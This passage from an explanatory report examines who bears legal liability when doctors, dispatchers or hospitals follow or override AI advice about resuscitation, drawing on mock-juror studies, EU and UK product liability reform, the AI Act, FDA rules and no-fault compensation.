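The radiologist was judged liable more often after disagreeing with AI that turned out to be right than in the version without AI, by about 17 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and 13 in the cancer case. The radiologist looked at the same scan and made the same mistake in both versions.

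Telling participants how often the AI was wrong removed this penalty in the brain-bleed case but had much less effect in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right and become more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learn it isn't.

A call-taker who disregarded an alert could use similar evidence. More than four in five of the Copenhagen software's alerts were wrong, and a jury that knew this might find that decision reasonable. A doctor who stopped CPR despite a 12% forecast of survival could point out that, even by the software's own forecast, 88 of every 100 such patients die. The error rate for forecasts of death would be less reliable evidence, because it comes partly from patients whose treatment doctors had ended.

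A later experiment by the same research group suggests that jurors' judgments also depend on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors in a study published in March 2026 read about the missed brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty after the single reading, compared with 53% after two readings.

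The second figure is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when there was no AI. The comparison is rough because the participants were different, but it suggests that an independent first judgement can remove most of the penalty for overriding AI. A resuscitation team could get the same protection if its leader decides aloud before hearing the software's estimate, as suggested earlier, and a colleague notes the time. Deciding in this order is probably medically safer too.

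Baird warns that radiologists have an incentive not to override AI, because an override that proves wrong will count against them. Patients then undergo extra tests that everyone pays for. In resuscitation, the equivalent would be sending more ambulances to false alarms and spending longer trying to revive patients who cannot survive.

### When the advice departs from standard care

Legal scholars once feared that doctors would reject good AI advice whenever it differed from standard care, because courts favour standard care. Tobia and colleagues tested this in March 2020 with a representative sample of 2,000 US adults, of whom 1,356 remained after comprehension checks and other exclusions.

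Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or five times as much, and her doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. In every version, the doctor's choice harmed her. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely on medical experts. The table gives the average ratings, and higher means more reasonable:

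| Participants | Standard advice: accepted | Standard advice: rejected | Unusual advice: accepted | Unusual advice: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, repeat study | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All four groups rated a doctor lower for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the advice was unusual, accepting or rejecting it made much less difference to the ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not stop doctors from using AI and may encourage them to follow its advice.

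The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points among US adults in 2020 to 0.71 in the repeat study. The two groups came from different survey panels, so attitudes may have changed less than this implies. In the repeat study, the average rating for every decision was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants generally saw even doctors who rejected standard advice as reasonable.

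The finding that people judge both responses to unusual advice alike is also weaker than it sounds, because Tacconelli and colleagues counted two ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points among US adults. That margin is wider than the 0.71-point penalty they regard as important.

How these results apply to CPR depends on what standard care is for the patient. After 25 minutes of asystole with no reversible cause, stopping is standard, so a doctor who rejected advice to stop might have to explain why. Advice to stop would be unusual after five minutes in a shockable rhythm, when standard care is to continue. The German doctors were about equally lenient towards a colleague who accepted advice, whether it was standard or unusual. If court experts think the same way, a doctor who followed unusual advice to stop might be judged leniently,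 and the law would protect patients from wrong advice less than they might hope.

None of these experiments involved a resuscitation. Participants read short descriptions and did not hear opposing lawyers or discuss the case as a jury would. Tacconelli and colleagues told their participants that the treatment had caused the harm, which is often the hardest thing to prove after a cardiac arrest. They also acknowledge that people may judge a doctor differently when the doctor has had to decide quickly.

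### Has a court decided a case like this?

No court appears to have ruled on AI advice about starting or stopping resuscitation. Tacconelli and colleagues say there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Most malpractice claims settle privately, and those that reach court take years.

Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*, a company web page for doctors, describes cases about electronic health records as the nearest guide. In those cases, courts have mainly looked at how the physician interpreted and acted on the software's output. If courts treat AI the same way, they will ask whether the doctor evaluated the recommendation critically and whether relying on it was reasonable in that situation. This prediction comes from a weak source, but it is consistent with the ordinary rules of negligence.

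### Hospitals, emergency services and developers

A family can sue the hospital as well as the doctor. Holm and colleagues explain that in England a hospital trust can be liable as the doctor's employer, and also directly if it failed to provide a safe system of care. An ambulance service can face both kinds of claim, although many US states give emergency services partial immunity.

Holm and colleagues describe a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who must use an AI system that she believes is better than the average cardiologist. The system gives one diagnosis a 76% probability, and she treats the patient for it. The diagnosis is wrong, which makes the treatment dangerous. She made the decision, but the hospital told her to use the system and gave her little time to question it. Overruling the system may also feel like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone.

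Holding the organisation directly liable suits many of the problems with emergency software better than blaming one person, because the organisation chooses the alert threshold, trains the staff, tests the software on local callers and decides what the screen shows during an outage. If a call-taker misses a cardiac arrest because the system was down and nobody could tell, the main failure is the organisation's.

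People also seem inclined to blame the organisation. In two studies published in 2026 and reported by the Institute of Metabolic Science at the University of Cambridge, people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain or consider legal action when an error involved AI as well as a physician. They reacted less strongly when the physician had actively reviewed the AI's advice.

EU data protection law is one reason a clinician will usually be involved. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. According to official guidance cited by Holm and colleagues, the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. This protects patients, but it also ensures that there is someone to blame. A clinician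 who has ten seconds to decide and is given no reasons for the recommendation is responsible for a decision they have little control over.

Suing the developer for negligence is harder. The family would have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty and could have foreseen the harm, which is difficult if nobody can explain the error. Product liability is strict, which avoids part of this problem. The family would still have to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

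Even then, one wrong prediction does not make software defective. Holm and colleagues imagine two systems that each identify 97% of patients with a certain cancer but miss different patients. A family could show that the other system would have caught their relative's cancer, yet both systems are equally good. The case against a developer is stronger when the errors are systematic, such as when a call-listening system regularly misses cardiac arrests if the caller has a particular accent.

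### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including cloud software, as a product, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). This settles a question that older laws in some countries had left uncertain.

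The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence if the claimant shows that the claim is plausible. In some circumstances, such as when the developer fails to disclose that evidence, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Sweden interprets these presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice, and that the directive leaves terms such as "excessive difficulty" undefined. Courts in different countries may therefore reach different results.

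Developers can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany and Sweden plan to keep this defence, while Finland's draft law leaves it out. A developer who trained a model on patients whose treatment doctors had ended early would struggle to use the defence now, because researchers have been publishing warnings about such data for years.

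The new directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Older software, such as a model a hospital has used since 2024, stays under the 1985 directive, although a substantial modification can bring it under the new one. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a manufacturer that can still supply updates remains in control of the product after selling it, so a developer may be liable for failing to correct a known danger.

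EU countries were slow to prepare. In June 2026, only Hungary had adopted its national law, and ten other countries had published drafts. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Ireland had not published a draft, although its government had said it would be on time.

The directive does not protect doctors, because it leaves national negligence law in place. A family can sue the developer over a defective product and the hospital over a careless decision. The developer may then argue that the doctor should have caught the error, and the hospital may blame the software.

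A second law, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove that someone's fault had caused the damage. The European Commission proposed it in 2022. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026), leaving fault-based claims to the law of each country.

The UK has not settled whether software counts as a product under its strict liability rules. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed that software and AI should count. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish a final report late in 2027.

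### When emergency software counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they cause harm and does not provide compensation. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending ambulances or triages emergency patients. The Copenhagen software and the Swedish system for choosing the next patient both appear to fit that description.

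Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

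The delay matters for liability because the required documents would be useful evidence. Until the duties apply, a call centre may have to negotiate for information about the software's accuracy and known weaknesses that the developer would later have to provide. The call centre could make providing it a condition of purchase.

### American rules and contracts

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision-support software. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must also advise health professionals rather than patients or bystanders, and let them independently review the basis for each recommendation.

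The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, excludes software for time-critical decisions from this exemption because the user has too little time to review the advice independently. A program that advises a team to stop CPR would therefore normally count as a device. One that helps a doctor prepare for a conversation about code status might be exempt if it clearly shows the reasons for its advice. Software that coaches a bystander does not qualify for the exemption because it does not advise a professional.

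FDA regulation gives hospitals some assurance about a product, but it does not settle whether a doctor was right to follow the product's advice for a particular patient. Suppliers of hospital software have often used contracts to limit their liability and make the hospital responsible for checking the output. Such a contract does not stop an injured patient from suing the supplier, but it can determine whether the hospital or the supplier finally pays. The new EU directive bars manufacturers from using contracts to limit what they owe the injured person, although businesses can still divide the cost among themselves.

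A hospital that accepts such a clause is promising that its staff will catch the software's mistakes. Before signing, it should check whether staff can realistically do this. A radiologist may have several minutes to examine a scan, but a resuscitation team leader has a few seconds during a pause in compressions to assess the software's advice.

### What the resuscitation guidelines mean for a defence

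Courts often treat professional guidelines as evidence of the standard of care. The 2025 European guidelines support a clinician who relies on established criteria more than one who relies on AI. Semeraro and colleagues would limit AI tools to research and controlled settings. Raffay and colleagues discuss AI only in connection with research, and ask developers to train it on data from the general population instead of privileged groups.

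A doctor who overrides an AI forecast can cite the guidelines in their defence, though this protection will weaken if later guidelines recommend AI. A hospital that has put the same tool into routine use would find that decision harder to defend, particularly if it has not tested the tool locally.

The guidelines could also count against a doctor who follows software. Raffay and colleagues advise against using several unvalidated factors to decide when to stop CPR, including blood gases, pupil reactions, certain other illnesses and age. The Japanese checklist described earlier, which researchers derived with AI, uses an age above 68 as one of its four criteria. A European doctor who stopped because of that checklist might have departed from the guideline even if good statistics supported the decision.

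Raffay and colleagues report that bystanders are more likely to help when they clearly understand their legal protection, but that the laws protecting them vary and are sometimes unclear. An app that coaches CPR could state the local rule in one sentence during training, because stating it during an emergency would delay compressions.

### Would another system work better?

Holm and colleagues argue that AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation, which pays patients for an unexpected injury without requiring them to prove that anyone was negligent. They point out that under a fault-based system, a doctor who reasonably trusts a highly accurate tool is not negligent when it errs. With such a tool, fewer patients suffer harm, but those who do may find it harder to get compensation.

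New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974. It pays for an injury that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of treatment, given the patient's underlying condition. Injured patients cannot sue for damages. Levies on earnings and general taxation fund the scheme. Reforms in 2005 gave more patients access to compensation but raised the cost.

Sweden and Denmark also have no-fault schemes, so fear of being sued is unlikely to explain much of the dispatchers' behavior in the Copenhagen and Swedish trials. Removing lawsuits therefore does not by itself lead staff to follow correct alerts.

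No-fault compensation suits decisions about stopping CPR less well than Holm and colleagues' general argument implies. Death is the usual outcome of cardiac arrest, so a scheme that pays for unexpected outcomes would still require someone to judge whether the patient might have lived. Pooled estimates for the universal termination-of-resuscitation rule indicate that, of 574 patients for whom crews would stop, 12 would have survived with continued treatment, but nobody can identify those 12.

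A scheme could pay none of the 574 families, which would be unfair to 12 of them, or pay all of them in full, which would be very expensive. It could also divide the money for 12 full payments equally among all 574 families. If full compensation were €200,000, each family would receive about €4,200. That would be fair on average, but a family might find it insulting to receive a cheque for a 2% chance that doctors had let their father die.

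No-fault compensation works better when investigators can identify the mistake, such as a call-taker missing an obvious cardiac arrest because the software was offline. Holm and colleagues suggest a fund, financed by the state and developers, that would pay patients promptly and could then try to recover the money from a developer whose product was at fault. Recovering the money would keep some pressure on developers to make safer software, which critics say no-fault schemes remove.

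Shared liability would keep lawsuits but divide the cost according to what each party controlled. A developer would pay for a flaw in the model, a hospital for choosing a bad threshold or failing to train staff, and a clinician for following advice that was obviously wrong. This seems fairer than holding only the clinician liable. But investigating each party's contribution would be expensive, and patients and their families might wait years while the defendants blamed one another. Making the hospital pay first and then recover the developer's share would spare them that wait.

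A safe harbour, a rule that protects clinicians from liability if they meet certain conditions, would be simpler, though its effects would depend heavily on those conditions. Protecting anyone who follows an approved AI tool would reduce fear of lawsuits, but doctors who overrode the tool would face even greater legal risk. If the tool advised stopping resuscitation and the team leader saw the patient gasp, the leader would be legally safer stopping than continuing.

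A better rule would protect clinicians who form their own judgement, consider the advice and briefly record why they followed or rejected it. It would protect both choices equally but would not cover gross carelessness. During CPR, the record could be a spoken sentence, such as "continuing because he is gasping", that a colleague notes down or the defibrillator's microphone picks up. Lawmakers would need to keep the requirement that short, or recording would distract staff from the patient.
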